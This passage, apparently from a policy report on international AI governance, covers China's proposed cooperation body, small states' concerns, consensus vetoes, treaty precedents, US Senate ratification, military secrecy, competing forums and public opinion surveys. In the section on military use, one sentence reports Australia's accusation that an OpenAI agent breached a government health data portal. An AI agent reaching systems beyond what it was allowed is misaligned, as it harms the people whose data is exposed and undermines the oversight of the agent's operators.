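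Beijing is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), summarises a closed meeting of specialists who discussed the plan. Speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and saw more display than commitment. The organisation offers members help with building AI capacity, so signing up to it is little evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on Chinese developers.

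The 2023 initiative also calls for testing by level of risk, with stricter management at higher levels. Risk levels could be easier to negotiate than the red lines described earlier. Two governments could first agree on how to measure risk and set light requirements for the lower levels before deciding what to forbid. However, they might never agree on the top level, which is the only one that matters for superintelligence.

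The specialists disagreed about how seriously Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk. Some thought that only evidence of human-level AI would persuade them, while others thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change their minds. Garekar reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said China missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result and has no intention of missing the next one. If he is right, Beijing would see a request to slow down while it is behind as a request to repeat that mistake, and only very strong evidence of danger would outweigh that concern.

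### Smaller states

Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley complained at the Bridgetown summit that small states often cannot influence rules that affect them. She warned that inequality will grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stays in a few wealthy regions, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She called for local infrastructure, more diverse data and training for workers.

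Rwanda's Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva said at the UN in September that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years, so "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He described companies discussing safety in one room and competing governments negotiating in another, while the countries that will use the technology wait outside. KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026) reports that he offered to host shared testing for the region.

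These governments do not all put safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that risks also arise wherever people use AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). A government with that view may care more about a faulty medical chatbot than about a laboratory in California. It might still join an agreement on superintelligence in return for money, training and access to models, just as poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol in return for similar help. The capacity fund that Guterres has proposed could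 pay for part of this if it finds donors.

### Consensus rules and vetoes

Under a consensus rule, one government can block an agreement that all the others support. This rule governs the UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks are held under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons that has 128 parties. In November 2026 around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Brazil's ambassador, whose country and six others had proposed formal negotiations, said that "diplomats are very slow", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

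The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has worked at least once against a weapon that hardly anyone yet had. In 1995 its members agreed on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. This is an encouraging precedent for banning a technology in advance, but armies could do without blinding lasers, whereas some governments expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world.

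States can also leave the forum. When an earlier round of the autonomous weapons talks ended in 2021, Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that campaigners wanted willing states to go ahead and then put pressure on the rest, as they had with anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a landmine ban outside the convention. Members of the resulting treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

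A single state outside a ban on superintelligence could build the system that every other state had renounced. The landmine treaty can do some good without universal membership, because each member that gives up mines makes some people safer. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. In 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

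It would make more sense to begin negotiations on superintelligence with the states that could build it. The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation conference, and other governments then bargained for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty opened for signature within a year. The United States and China currently have no such draft for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

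### How long treaties take

The table compares three completed treaties with the autonomous weapons talks, which began in 2014, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*.

| Treaty or talks | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
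| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Landmine treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 2 years and 5 months |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | No text | – | At least 14 years if states agree in 2028 |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most useful precedent for AI negotiators. American, British and Soviet diplomats argued for years about inspections of underground nuclear tests. That July they left those tests out and finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned only explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It ended most radioactive fallout, but the superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

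Governments could reach an AI agreement faster by first limiting only very large data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving small sites and research on algorithms for later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took a long time to negotiate, partly because governments had to work out how inspectors could enter private factories. An AI treaty with similar inspection powers could take just as long if negotiators started from nothing.

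Preparatory work can save some of that time. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Its preparatory commission still built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. States could likewise build and test the inspection devices described earlier while they negotiated the limits. They would also need to choose the conditions for entry into force carefully. An AI treaty that took effect without the United States or China would achieve little, but requiring many other states to ratify it first would give each of them a veto.

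### Ratification by the US Senate

An American president can sign a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against. China's government faces no comparable obstacle. Chinese negotiators therefore have to consider whether the Senate would approve what an American president agrees to.

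The president can avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but a successor can cancel it just as easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. A third method requires only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. In 1972 Congress used it to approve a five-year agreement that set the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. This method might also suit a short, renewable AI agreement, which would give both countries a chance to revise compute limits as training became more efficient.

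US senators are more willing to approve a treaty when domestic industry supports it. In September 2022 they voted 69 to 27 for an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts the use of certain refrigerants. American manufacturers, which already made the substitutes and wanted access to foreign markets, supported the amendment. Some AI companies now ask for binding rules, but they disagree about which ones.

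### Secrecy and military use

Much of the information an agreement would need is secret. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that creates a classified process for deciding which frontier models the government wants to see before release. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly completed a framework for this in August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed it to write its own rules. Foreign governments also need it, since they cannot align their thresholds with an American one they have not seen.

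Military use makes governments even more cautious. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Trump and Xi have not defined them, and although Bessent described their understanding on human involvement in an interview, VOA reports that no written statement from the summit mentions it. An American presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that voluntarily followed an international code on military AI could therefore lose government business.

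Most existing rules avoid the problem by excluding military AI. Another option is a narrow agreement between armed forces. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and required regular meetings between officers. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The agreement did not require either navy to reveal its plans or reduce its fleet.

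The planned US–China incident channel resembles it, but earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could soon need the new channel. VOA reports that Australia, an American ally, has already accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, and a misunderstanding between the United States and China would be harder to clear up. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. For lesser incidents, a channel run by technical staff might be more reliable, because they could keep talking when their leaders would not.

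### Dependence on companies

Governments need the expertise of the companies they want to regulate, because few officials understand frontier models as well as the people who build them. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders on regulation and infrastructure. A new commission of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, includes heads of state and executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Under the White House accord, the companies will develop safety standards themselves.

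Governments could draw on AI companies' technical knowledge while still writing the rules and sending the inspectors themselves, as they did with chemical companies for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical companies advised negotiators on how to protect trade secrets, and governments held trial inspections at working factories before they finished the text, which exposed practical problems early. AI companies could take part in similar trials at a data centre. However, little of the chemical industry's profit came from anything the treaty would ban, whereas limits on frontier AI would affect the main product of several developers.

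The specialists at the closed meeting generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed outside government institutes as well. These evaluators would make governments less reliant on the companies' own accounts, but governments would still need people who could interpret the findings.

### Competing forums

Several forums now compete for governments' attention. The table uses the figures that Tanner and colleagues give for the summer of 2026.

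| Forum | Led by | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN | All 193 member states | Opportunities, access, safety and human rights |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 signatories | Cooperation and help with building AI capacity |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| G7 | France in 2026 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU and invited guests | Child safety, incident sharing and infrastructure |
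| AI for Good Global Commission | International Telecommunication Union | About 44 leaders of states, UN agencies and companies | Access for people who are still offline |

A government can belong to several of these groups. Germany, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Call for Control in September. The United States also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement favouring entrepreneurship and innovation, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Competition among the groups hurts small countries most, because a ministry with two AI specialists cannot prepare for five sets of meetings. Large countries that dislike a proposal in one forum can take the issue to a friendlier one. Some specialists feared that the Chinese and American groups would split the world into two camps, perhaps with different technical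 standards for AI agents.

The UN could coordinate these efforts, but its position is uncertain. The Global Dialogue's mandate so far includes no session after the one in New York in May 2027.

Technical agreements offer a way around the rivalry, because countries can adopt them without joining a bloc. In 1988 a committee of central banks and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed on how much capital international banks should hold. Its standard was not binding, yet more than 100 countries eventually adopted it, partly because banks that met it found it easier to do business abroad. A small group of AI institutes could similarly agree on test methods and incident reports. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. AI standards could have the same weakness as the banking standard, which many banks learned to satisfy while taking risks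 it did not count. It did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Shortage of testing staff

Evaluators are scarce even in rich countries. The UK AI Security Institute, among the largest of its kind, reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, described earlier, uses six people for four months, or two person-years. At that rate, a country with ten specialists could complete five such assessments a year if they did nothing else. A worldwide agreement that expected every member to do its own testing would therefore exclude most members in practice.

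Countries can solve much of this by sharing assessments. The World Health Organization assesses medicines for HIV, malaria and other diseases, and many governments without a strong drug regulator rely on its findings when they buy or approve them. Rwanda's offer would extend this to AI in Africa, and Guterres has pointed to a UN network of 27 centres of expertise in five regions, according to Berliner Zeitung. A shared centre could also test models in local languages, which institutes elsewhere may neglect. But a developer can update a model more easily than a factory can secretly change a medicine, so an AI centre would have to repeat its tests much more often.

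### Public opinion

Surveys find broad support for regulation, but the questions rarely mention its drawbacks. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of the respondents, 70% considered regulation necessary and 76% wanted it to include international laws. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the survey concerned AI in general, not superintelligence.

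In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development. The question did not mention China, and some respondents might have answered differently if told that a rival would not slow down.

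People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate it effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. A regime run by the United States and China alone would therefore begin with little public trust. All three surveys took place before the Hugging Face breach, which may have changed opinions.

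Public concern can help a treaty through the Senate. By the early 1960s scientists had found radioactive strontium from nuclear tests in children's teeth, and parents' alarm helped President Kennedy win approval of the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 to 19. Concern about AI is less focused. According to Tanner and colleagues, specialists thought people in Western countries mainly feared losing their jobs and widely saw the technology as inevitable. A treaty against loss of control would do little for voters worried about their jobs, and those who think AI can't be stopped have little reason to demand one.
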